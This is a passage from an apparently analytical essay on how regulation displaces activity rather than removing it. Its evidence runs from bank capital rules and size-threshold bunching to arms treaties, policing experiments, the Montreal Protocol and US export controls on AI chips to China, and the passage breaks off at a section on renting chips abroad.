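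A bank's capital could be low for reasons that also make it want to sell loans, so Irani and colleagues looked for a change in capital that came from outside the banks. In June 2012, American regulators proposed their version of Basel III, the agreement that raised capital requirements after the financial crisis. The proposal was unexpectedly strict about some items, including banks' rights to collect mortgage payments for a fee. Banks that held a lot of these rights now had less capital for regulatory purposes, although nothing had happened to their business loans.

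Banks with larger unexpected shortfalls sold more of their corporate loans in the next quarter, and the non-bank share of the affected loans rose. Each percentage point of shortfall raised the chance that a bank would sell a given loan share by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.5%. This is good evidence that capital rules move loans to non-banks, but Basel III can't explain the whole shift, because non-banks' share grew especially quickly between 2002 and 2006, before Basel III.

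### What non-bank lenders did in 2008

Irani and colleagues also examined how non-bank lenders behaved in the 2008 crisis. This evidence shows what can happen to displaced loans under stress, but it predates Basel III, so it can't show what the new rules did.

They took the loans outstanding at the end of 2006 and checked which had left the register two years later. A loan leaves the register when its lenders don't renew it. They also separated non-banks by how easily they could lose their own funding. Hedge funds, securities dealers and many investment funds can lose it quickly in a panic, while insurers and pension funds have long-term funding.

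When fragile non-banks provided 10 percentage points more of a loan's funding, the loan was 4.2 percentage points more likely to leave the register. A larger share from insurers and pension funds had no such effect. Companies that had relied on fragile lenders didn't make up the difference with other syndicated loans, and the publicly listed ones also had slower employment growth.

The total effect in 2008 was probably small. Fragile non-banks provided only 2% of the average loan's funding, so by this estimate they account for less than one percentage point of a 66% exit rate. They may also have lent to riskier companies, although the study found no evidence of this in the borrowers' finances before the crisis or their performance during it.

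### Regulation and technology in the mortgage market

Non-banks can also grow because they offer something better. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) tried to separate this cause from regulation in American home loans. Non-banks' share of new home lending rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. Online lenders made about a quarter of the non-banks' loans in 2015. They charged slightly higher interest rates than other lenders but still gained customers, apparently because applying was easier.

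Non-banks gained more in counties where the local banks faced larger increases in regulatory burden. Buchak and colleagues then built a model of competition between banks, online lenders and other non-banks. In the model, regulation accounts for about 60% of the non-banks' growth and technology for 30%. An earlier draft gave 55% and 35%, so the exact numbers depend on modeling choices.

The 60% is a share of the non-banks' growth, not a displacement rate. If non-banks gained 20 percentage points of the market, regulation accounts for about 12 of them, but to calculate L we would also need to know how much lending the banks gave up because of regulation. The study finds that non-banks filled only part of the gap, which suggests that L was below 100%. "Regulation" here also includes lawsuits over earlier mortgages and a change of supervisor for some banks, so capital requirements account for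 only part of the 60%.

Non-banks could grow this fast because they sell almost all their mortgages to investors, usually with a guarantee from a government-backed agency. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) found that non-banks have much more trouble replacing banks in loans that a lender has to keep and fund itself. How much lending a capital rule displaces therefore depends partly on whether someone is willing to buy the loans, and in the mortgage market the government helped to provide the buyers.

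### Non-bank lending in 2025 and 2026

Non-banks held $256.8 trillion in 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets, and grew by 9.4% that year while banks grew by 4.7%. These are the broadest global figures, and they come from the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators.

This total is a poor measure of displaced lending because it includes pension funds, insurers and funds that own shares. Rising share prices accounted for much of its growth. The FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) also gives a narrower figure of $76.3 trillion for activities that may create bank-like risks. Most of that is in investment funds whose investors could all try to withdraw at once. Only $6.1 trillion is in finance companies and similar lenders that rely on short-term funding.

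The closest modern equivalent to the loans in the British study is private credit, in which funds and other non-banks lend directly to companies. It totaled $1.5 to 2.0 trillion at the end of 2024, according to an FSB estimate reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB warns on private credit vulnerabilities* (2026).

Nobody knows how much of this lending banks would have done under looser rules. The FSB lists bank regulation since the crisis as one cause of the growth, alongside investors' search for higher returns and borrowers' demand for fast, tailored loans. *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr 2026) describes how private credit financed digital companies by lending against their cash flows and intangible assets, such as software. Banks might have refused some of those loans under any capital rule. If so, those loans are new lending rather than displaced lending.

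### Whether the risk has fallen, moved or become harder to see

People who think the shift has made finance safer point to how private credit lenders fund themselves. A bank promises depositors their money on demand but lends it out for years, so a rumor can start a run that brings it down. The FSB judges that most private credit lenders are not generally vulnerable to runs and tend not to rely on short-term market funding. If their loans go bad, their investors lose money, but the lenders are less likely to have to stop lending suddenly. If this argument is right, k in the formula for net harm (the harm from a displaced unit relative to a removed one) would be below 1.

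Critics reply that some of the risk returns to the banks, because banks lend to the non-banks. In May 2026, HSBC reported an unexpected $400 million loss linked to the collapse of Market Financial Solutions, a British mortgage lender. The Standard's *Watchdog flags risks in banks growing private credit ties* reports this loss and the FSB's estimate that banks' total exposure to private credit is below 0.5% of their assets. That share is small, though an individual bank's may be far larger. In the American mortgage market, much of the risk went to the government agencies that guarantee the loans.

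The risk has also become harder to measure. When the FSB collected its 2024 data, the participating countries had no standard definition of private credit in their official statistics and had to identify lenders from indirect evidence, so estimates of banks' exposure are also uncertain. Private credit has not yet been through a long recession at its present size, and default rates were rising in 2026. The EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026) reports that the EU's financial supervisors named private credit a key vulnerability that autumn. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns more generally that rising debt and withdrawals could expose weaknesses in investment funds.

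For the British branches, the first view is easier to defend. With L at 33%, a displaced loan would have to be three times as harmful as the original to cancel the benefit. A branch that holds 8% capital where a British bank would hold 11% is less able to absorb losses, but that alone seems unlikely to triple the harm. The formula also leaves out the benefit of having more capital behind the loans that remain at regulated banks.

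Private credit is harder to judge because there are no good estimates of L or k. The 2008 results suggest that k depends less on whether the new lender is a bank than on how quickly its funders can withdraw their money. A pension fund that takes over a loan may well make the system safer, while a hedge fund that borrows from week to week could make it more fragile.

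## What happens just below a limit on size or number

When a rule applies only above a certain size, as a cap on training compute would, avoidance is unusually easy to see because activity bunches just below the limit. The bunching alone does not show how much damage the avoidance does.

### How to measure bunching

Researchers first estimate how many cases of each size there would be without the rule. The number of firms, for example, normally falls smoothly as size increases, so a curve fitted to the counts away from the limit gives an estimate of the counts near it. Researchers then count the excess cases below the limit and the missing cases above it.

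Suppose a duty begins at 50 employees, and an imaginary country has these firms:

| Employees | Firms expected without the duty | Firms observed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 103 | 103 | 0 |
| 49 | 100 | 190 | +90 |
| 50 | 97 | 47 | −50 |
| 51 | 94 | 64 | −30 |
| 52 | 91 | 81 | −10 |
| 53 | 88 | 88 | 0 |

The 90 extra firms with 49 employees match the 90 missing between 50 and 52. If these are the same firms, 50 of them gave up one employee, 30 gave up two and 10 gave up three, for a total of 140 jobs. Firms that would have had 53 employees went above 49 anyway, so the duty presumably costs them less than doing without four workers. Economists use this reasoning to work out a rule's cost from the width of the gap.

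Bunching reduces the duty's coverage much more than it reduces jobs. Without bunching, the 90 firms would have employed 4,550 people, all covered by the duty. They now employ 4,410, and the duty covers none of them.

*Bunching*, a review by Kleven (2016), distinguishes kinks, where the cost of each additional unit changes at the limit, from notches, where the total cost jumps. Most size limits are notches. They leave a gap in the distribution of firm sizes just above the limit, because a firm that goes one employee over pays the whole cost of the duty for very little extra output.

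The method can give wrong results if the true curve isn't smooth. It also detects only responses near the limit. If the duty leads a firm to hire 480 people instead of 500, there will be no spike anywhere.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council to represent its staff, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In manufacturing firms' tax returns for 2000, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a bulge in the number of firms that began at about 46 employees and peaked at 49, followed by a gap that lasted until about 59. Firms also tended to stay at 49 employees. Of those with 49, 12% had exactly 49 again the next year, while 4% of those with 47 stayed at 47.

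Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. In their model, French wages can't fall far enough to absorb this cost, so the duties reduce national output by about 3.4%, mainly by raising unemployment. If wages were fully flexible, the loss would be 1.3%. These estimates depend more on a shortage of firms at every size above the gap than on the spike at 49.

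However, the firms had counted their own employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, which are hard to falsify because every entry belongs to a real person. The spike at 49 disappeared in the rebuilt data. The share of firms under-reporting their headcount jumped from about 50% to 70% at the 50-employee line, so many firms that reported 49 employees had more.

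Under-reporting seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49, but barely jumped when actual size did. Unions and employees often know only the published figure. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as the others, which suggests that the rule hardly restrained their real size.

Garicano and colleagues had considered whether firms were under-reporting their workers, and thought it unlikely to explain much. France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Firms that reported 49 workers also invested unusually large amounts per worker, which suggested they were buying machines instead of hiring. But under-reporting would produce the same pattern, because a firm that reports its investment correctly and leaves out four workers appears to invest more per worker than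 it does.

Some firms probably did stay small, since Garicano and colleagues also find a weaker drop at 50 in one version of the payroll data. Still, the 3.4% figure is hard to trust because it depends on the assumptions that firms reporting 49 employees have 49 and that firms above the limit comply.

### Japanese cars that gained weight

Carmakers in Japan changed the product itself. Japan's fuel-economy targets become easier in steps as cars get heavier. Under the standard that applied until 2010, the target was 13 km per liter for a car just under 1,520 kg, but 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kg. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to make a car just heavy enough to qualify for an easier target.

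Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, sorted the models on sale from 2001 to 2008 into groups 10 kg wide. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the groups at the steps. Then they raised the curve between the steps until its total matched the actual number of models, because the extra models at each step would otherwise have had weights between the steps. At 1,520 kg there were 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the spikes moved too, so it is very unlikely that buyers simply preferred cars of those weights.

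Ito and Sallee estimate that the rule made about 10% of models heavier, by 110 kg on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the rule partly offset the fuel savings it was meant to produce. They are also more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the additional deaths at about $1 billion a year. This assumes that the heavier models sell as well as the rest, since the data are counts of models, not sales.

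The sliding target is meant to help makers of large cars, who would find a single target for all cars much harder to meet. Ito and Sallee point out that manufacturers could even out the costs of compliance by trading credits under a single target, and then nobody would gain from adding weight.

### Banks just under an asset limit

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 set stricter rules for American banks with more than $50 billion in assets, including regular tests of whether they could survive a crisis. In 2019, regulators replaced that threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. If banks had been bunching just below $50 billion to avoid the stricter rules, the bunching should have moved to just below the new thresholds.

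When the $50 billion threshold for large banks was replaced by thresholds at $100 billion and $250 billion, the clustering of banks moved too, according to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026). Before the change, about 75% of the quarterly observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterward that excess shrank, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. A new cluster appeared below $100 billion and a weaker one below $250 billion. Five banks still crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it.

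Banks may cross a regulatory threshold because the cost is modest. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) used bunching to estimate that the Dodd–Frank rules cost a bank just above $50 billion about $4 million a year. The Cleveland Fed attributes about $1 million of that to the $50 billion threshold itself. In an earlier presentation, Alvero and colleagues equated the $4 million with the cost of 52 extra compliance officers, or 0.52% of the bank's profits. Most survey estimates are much higher, perhaps because banks have a reason to exaggerate when asked what regulation costs them.

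Business can also move to banks that were already small. Another part of the Dodd–Frank Act limits the debit-card fees that banks with more than $10 billion in assets can charge. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank critical of the limit, describes how financial technology companies issue cards through smaller banks and keep the higher fees, as long as no partner bank grows past $10 billion. No bank has to shrink for this to work, so a study of bunching could miss it.

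Emissions trading systems that exempt small firms have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues' review found that the small firms that take over the output also pollute more. The exemption can therefore cancel the rule's benefit even if these firms take over only part of the output that regulated firms lose.

### Air pollution on days without a monitor

People can also look smaller than they are when a regulator measures only some of the time. American counties must keep particle pollution below federal limits. The Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites run their monitors only every sixth day, because this costs about half as much as running them daily. The agency publishes the dates in advance.

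In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7% when the previous month's pollution exceeded the level of the annual limit. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap at six-day sites disappeared after the monitor closed.

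Polluters seem to have cut back on monitored days without making up for it later, so L, the displacement rate, was probably close to zero. Zou found that after a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and changed little on the other days. If factories had been saving their dirtiest work for unmonitored days, pollution on those days should have fallen once there was no longer any reason to move it.

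The monitor's average is still misleadingly low. With a gap of 1.6%, it is about 1.3% below the true average for all six days. In the counties most likely to break the limit, the gap is 7% and the monitor's average is about 5.5% too low.

Local governments may have helped. They were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. There is also evidence of interference with the monitors. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 monitors and identified 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns coincided suspiciously with pollution alerts.

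### Warships, nuclear tests and missiles

Measurement is harder between rival countries, because neither can send inspectors wherever it likes. Their arms treaties have therefore tended to limit large objects and events that others can detect from a distance, and the competition has often continued in whatever the treaty left out. The evidence for this is weaker than for firms or cars, because there is no comparison group of similar great powers without a treaty. We can only compare what happened before and after each treaty.

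In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. Other warships could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but a country could build as many of them as it wanted. Most cruisers built during the First World War had displaced less than 6,000 tons. By the late 1930s, the five navies had built about 50 cruisers designed to displace 10,000 tons or close to it, all with 8-inch guns.

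A further treaty in 1930 limited the American, British and Japanese totals of these ships, so the three navies turned to large cruisers with 6-inch guns. Japan later refitted four of its own with 8-inch guns. Italy under-reported, as some French firms did. It declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they displaced more than 11,000.

The treaty may not have caused all the growth in cruisers. The negotiators chose 10,000 tons partly because Britain already had cruisers of nearly that size, and navies with distant colonies wanted long-range ships. The limit on battleships held for more than a decade. The United States, Britain and Japan scrapped or canceled dozens of them, and the signatories started very few new ones until the 1930s. A cruiser was much cheaper than a battleship and far weaker in a fight, so for most purposes k, the harm from a displaced unit relative to a removed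 one, was well below 1.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had a sharper effect on what it covered. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and the negotiators couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so those tests stayed legal. The three countries' approximate totals were:

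| Period | Atmosphere, space or water | Underground | All tests per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1945 to August 1963 | 460 | 120 | 32 |
| August 1963 to 1992 | 0 | 1,220 | 42 |

On these averages, the prohibited tests fell by about 25 a year and underground tests rose by about 35, which would make L roughly 140%. But that figure depends heavily on the baseline. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 175 tests in 1962, more than in any later year. The United States had also begun moving its tests underground before the treaty.

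For many people the treaty's goal was to reduce radioactive fallout, and it succeeded, since rock contains most of the radioactive material from an underground test. France and China, which didn't sign, set off nearly 70 more explosions in the atmosphere, but they would probably have done so without the treaty. The treaty did much less to slow weapons development, because designers kept testing underground until the 1990s, when computer simulation largely replaced explosions. Very large bombs were an exception, because they are difficult to test underground. The biggest underground test was about a tenth as powerful as the biggest Soviet test in the atmosphere.

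In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their long-range missiles on land and in submarines. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but they couldn't show how many warheads were inside each missile, and the agreement set no limit on that. In the late 1970s, the United States still had 1,710 launchers:

| American missiles | Number | Warheads each | Warheads |
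| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land-based, newer | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Land-based, older | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Submarine, newer | 496 | about 10 | about 4,960 |
| Submarine, older | 160 | 1 (three that hit a single target) | 160 |
| Total | 1,710 | | about 7,270 |

The same launchers could therefore strike more than four times as many targets as with one warhead each. The Soviet Union followed by putting multiple warheads on its own missiles from the mid-1970s, with up to ten on the largest.

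The move to multiple warheads began before the freeze, in the 1960s, when American engineers developed them partly to overwhelm missile defenses. The first entered service in 1970. The freeze did stop the Soviet buildup of launchers, which had been running at about 200 a year on land alone. But the added warheads may have been worse than added launchers would have been. A missile with ten warheads can threaten several enemy missiles, and one successful hit on its silo destroys all ten, so both sides have more reason to fire first in a crisis. In 1991, the two countries agreed to limit warheads as well and to inspect each other's missiles.

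### How much harm remains below the line

A spike just below a limit can be a sign that people are complying. If the speed limit is 70 miles an hour, many drivers will do 69, which doesn't mean the limit has failed. Similarly, the Cleveland Fed says that regulators who deliberately set stricter rules for larger banks should expect some bunching below the size threshold.

The height of the spike is also a poor measure of what a rule has achieved. Suppose the limit is 100 and harm is proportional to size. A project reduced from a planned 105 to 99 still does 94% of the harm it would have done, while one reduced from 1,000 to 99 does about 10%. Each adds one case to the spike, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the larger project.

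That benefit disappears if the owner can instead run ten projects of 99, and if those ten do as much harm as one large project. Sometimes small ones can't replace a large one, as when several cruisers could not do the work of a battleship. But ten warheads can destroy ten targets whether they arrive on ten missiles or on one.

When a rule requires firms above a certain size to do something useful, a small change in a firm's size can eliminate the whole benefit. A 1995 reform of the Community Reinvestment Act, an American law that encourages lending in poorer neighborhoods, introduced a stricter evaluation for banks with more than $250 million in assets. A bank that stops at $249 million instead of $255 million is only 2% smaller, but it avoids that evaluation. *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) found that banks slowed their growth to stay below the line, and that banks near it rejected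 more loans to the low- and moderate-income borrowers the law was written to help.

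## Cases where little was displaced

Activity doesn't always move when a government restricts it. In Colombia, municipalities next to those where coca was sprayed also ended up with less coca, and companies under the Tokyo and Saitama emissions schemes cut emissions at sites that the schemes didn't cover. Stronger evidence comes from policing, where researchers have run randomized experiments, and from the treaty that ended most production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

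### Police on high-crime streets

About half of a city's crime typically happens at a small number of street corners, bars and blocks. Hot spots policing concentrates officers on those places, but offenders might just move nearby.

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of hot spots policing. In 27 of the studies, researchers randomly chose which places got the extra police. In Philadelphia, for example, researchers ranked 120 hot spots by number of violent crimes, matched them in pairs, and randomly assigned one of each pair to 12 weeks of foot patrols.

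To look for displacement, researchers usually draw a catchment area of a block or two around each hot spot, whether or not the hot spot got extra police. They then compare how crime changed around the hot spots that got extra police with how it changed around those that didn't. Only 46 of the 78 tests measured displacement.

Crime fell noticeably at the hot spots in 62 of the 78 tests. A newer paper, *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime?* (2026), estimates the average reduction at 16%. Braga and colleagues found that spillover benefits were more likely than displacement in the surrounding areas, though there were exceptions, including tests in Jacksonville and Sacramento. In Philadelphia, violent crime fell by 23% in the patrolled areas. Some crime also moved there, but *A location discrete choice model of crime* reports a net reduction of 53 violent crimes.

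Two later reviews agree. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) covered 56 studies of policing aimed at social and physical disorder, and found that the reductions in crime extended into surrounding areas. *The effects of hot spots policing on violence* (Turchan and Braga, 2024) found less violence at hot spots and no evidence that it moved elsewhere. However, its 38 tests come from an earlier review, so they are not independent confirmation.

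A study in Jersey City helps explain why offenders may not move. Researchers observed one street drug market and one prostitution site during a police crackdown, and interviewed people the police had arrested. Activity fell by 58% at the drug market and 45% at the prostitution site. It also fell in the surrounding blocks, and the interviews confirmed that offenders had not moved there. A drug market needs passing customers, places to hide the drugs and neighbors who won't intervene, and nearby corners may lack some of these.

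Officers in Peterborough, England, and Glendale, Arizona, didn't always stay inside their hot spots, so some of the apparent spillover benefit may have come from officers deterring crime in person nearby.

### The Bogotá experiment

In 2016, Bogotá's government let researchers randomize policing on a much larger scale. The city has 136,984 street segments, each a stretch of street between two intersections. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) selected 1,919 segments with moderate to high crime and assigned 756 of them to extra patrols. For eight months, police spent about 77 more minutes a day on these segments, on top of the usual 92. The city also assigned 201 segments to better lighting and cleaning, including 75 of those assigned to extra patrols. It hired no additional officers, but because each patrol area had about 130 segments, those without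 extra patrols lost only around a minute a day each.

The researchers sorted the remaining segments by their distance from the treated ones. Crime did not differ significantly between segments 250 to 500 meters away and those farther out, so they used both groups for comparison and looked for displacement within 250 meters. Their estimates for crimes reported to the police were:

| Effect | Segments | Change per segment | Total change |
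| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patrols, on the same street | 756 | −0.098 | −74 |
| City services, on the same street | 201 | −0.133 | −27 |
| Patrols, within 250 meters | 52,095 | +0.017 | +872 |
| City services, within 250 meters | 21,286 | +0.002 | +42 |
| Net change | | | +813 |

Taken literally, these figures give a displacement rate, L, of about 900%, meaning that each crime the police deterred led to nine others, which is hard to believe. None of the four effects is statistically significant, and the 90% interval for the net change runs from 583 fewer crimes to 1,720 more.

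In the version published in 2021, Blattman and colleagues conclude that they can rule out a reduction of more than 2% in total crime. Untreated segments averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months, so the 882 treated segments would have had about 650 without treatment. Eliminating all of those crimes would have cut the city's total by only about 1.6%. The result therefore rules out large spillover benefits, but it can't show that crime moved.

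The best estimates are that property crimes rose by 990 across the city and violent crimes fell by 177, including 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. None of these changes is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the effects on property and violent crime is significant at the 10% level. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who avoids one street still wants to steal, while someone the police keep out of a fight may not start another. The mayor's office attributed 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 to fights.

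This explanation is plausible, but the violent crime estimates are not robust. Most of the estimated citywide fall comes from segments near those with better city services, though residents barely noticed the services, and this effect disappears under other models of distance. The estimated 26% fall on the patrolled segments also shrinks by more than half and loses statistical significance under those models.

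### Why smaller trials could miss displacement

Blattman and colleagues point out that the median hot spots study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Suppose patrols prevent six of the 40 crimes at each of 30 hot spots, and half of those six move to a surrounding area that had 200 crimes. The total across all the surrounding areas rises from 6,000 to 6,090. A total of that size typically varies by nearly 80 through chance alone, so the study would probably miss a displacement rate of 50%.

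Many studies also looked for displacement only within 100 to 150 meters, and some measured it only after the extra patrols had ended. They would have missed a thief who moved three blocks away, or one who moved back when the police left.

Pooling many trials reduces the effect of chance, but only if each trial's uncertainty is reported correctly. Blattman and colleagues doubt that it is. In an earlier review by Braga and co-authors, eight of 13 spillover estimates were so precise that chance would produce them less than once in 1,000 trials. The estimates from the Bogotá trial were never that precise, although the trial was far larger. Faulty methods can also exaggerate displacement. When Blattman and colleagues analyzed their own data without correcting for how treated streets cluster together, displacement looked much larger and highly significant.

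The policing evidence is good enough, especially for violent crime, to reject the assumption that most crime moves to nearby streets. It doesn't show that L is zero, and neither the small trials nor the Bogotá experiment could detect offenders who moved to a distant part of the city.

### The treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Later amendments required industrialized countries to end nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

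Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, so manufacturers cannot legally make CFCs for ordinary uses in any country. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which made it costly to stay out, and richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to other chemicals. Deadlines differed between countries, which caused some displacement. In the 1990s, smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Europe from countries that could still make them.

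People kept buying refrigerators and air conditioners, so much of the demand moved to other chemicals. Many manufacturers eventually chose hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost no damage to the ozone layer. The relative harm k was therefore close to zero for ozone, so even a high displacement rate did little damage to it.

HFCs do warm the climate. Over a century, a tonne of the HFC that replaced the CFC in most car air conditioners causes about 1,400 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The figure for the CFC is nearly 11,000, so k was about an eighth for the climate. The switch reduced warming too, but HFC use grew quickly as more people bought air conditioners. In 2016, governments extended the treaty to cut HFCs by more than 80% over about three decades.

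### The unexpected rise in CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly in foam, and it leaks slowly from old buildings and appliances, so emissions should have kept falling after production ended. In 2018, however, scientists reported that emissions had risen. Global emissions in 2014–2016 were about 25% above the 2002–2012 average, according to Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021).

Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan were close enough to detect pollution from eastern China. Researchers combined the stations' measurements with weather data to trace the gas to its source. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that the region's annual emissions were around 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly because of emissions from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. The increase more than doubled the region's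 emissions and accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise.

This was a violation rather than displacement, because the treaty already covered China. Even the whole global rise in emissions was only about 4% of the late-1980s peak of roughly 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. Illegal production was probably several times larger than that rise, though, because foam holds most of the gas for years.

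The studies and other investigations led the Chinese government to crack down, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used the same two stations to measure emissions afterward. Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline* reports that the region's annual emissions fell by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 level, to around 5,000 tonnes in 2019. Global emissions fell by 26%, to about 52,000 tonnes. According to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*, both totals were back to their pre-2013 levels.

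### When displacement stays small

One explanation for these results is that some opportunities exist only in particular places. This fits the Jersey City drug market, and it fits the estimated rise in property crime in Bogotá, where a thief can find a phone to steal on almost any busy street. It fits less well with a study of car theft in Buenos Aires, since thieves can steal cars almost anywhere. After a terrorist attack, police guarded 37 blocks with Jewish centers, and car thefts there fell by 75%. The researchers found no displacement to blocks one or two away. Perhaps some thieves don't bother to look elsewhere, or 37 blocks were too few for the study to detect displacement.

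How hard a policy is to avoid also matters, but a policy can reduce harm even when avoiding it is easy. In an experiment with police checkpoints in Rajasthan, India, drunk drivers took other roads, which required only a short detour. Nighttime accidents still fell by 17% and deaths by 25%.

The Montreal Protocol presumably also worked better because a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, with the American company DuPont alone making about a quarter. Governments could find these companies easily, and the companies had the skills to develop replacements. However, the illegal production in eastern China came after the large companies had stopped, so having few producers helps only while it is hard for new ones to start. Having few producers is also not essential for avoiding displacement, since crime in the hot spots studies often did not move elsewhere even though many unconnected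 people commit it.

Substitutes reduce the incentive to evade a rule only if they are cheap as well as available. Foam makers in China could legally buy other chemicals, but some used CFC-11 anyway, presumably because it cost less.

Monitoring exposed the CFC-11 violations without relying on any government's reports. But emissions began rising in 2013, five years before scientists announced it, and the two stations could trace only the part that came from eastern China. Eastern China accounts for about 60% of the later global decline in emissions. The source of the rest is unknown, and NRDC thinks it was probably somewhere the monitoring network doesn't cover.

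## What export controls on AI chips have displaced

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. This is the closest existing case to a cap on training runs, because companies train large models on thousands of these chips. But the controls restrict who can get the chips, while a cap would restrict how anyone uses them, so the controls are more like those on fentanyl's precursors than the ban on fentanyl. The regulated activity is the supply of advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the target outcome is China's ability to develop and use the most capable AI, especially for military purposes.

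### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule, which restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and how fast they exchange data with one another. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,500 of them in a year, before BIS restricted both models in October 2023.

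Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200, and sold roughly 1.5 million of them in China. Like the Japanese cars that gained weight, the H800 and H20 were redesigned to fit a rule. Nvidia reduced the H800's performance so little that the first limit barely restricted training. It reduced the H20's far more, though the chip's fast memory still made it good at inference.

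Later changes went in both directions:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a license for the H20 |
| May 2025 | It announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, but China then restricts imports of the chip |
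| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of the H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the rental of chips abroad to Chinese companies |

The January 2026 rule caps shipments of each product to China at half of what American customers receive, according to the Federal Register. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* describes H200 shipments as stalled.

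The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. BIS sets the threshold in its own unit of chip performance, equivalent to only about 760 H100s using the conversion in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). BIS counts data centers that work as a single system together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large service across sites. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think diversion to China is most likely.

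### Where Chinese companies get their computing power

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up every source of computing power it could identify. It measured the total in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak arithmetic speed relative to an H100.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
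| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers have sold worldwide. A companion ChinaTalk article also estimates 2.8 million, working backward from the computing power that Chinese models seem to need, but it warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

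These figures don't measure displacement, because they include legal imports and some chips that Chinese companies would have made or rented abroad even without controls.

### Renting chips abroad

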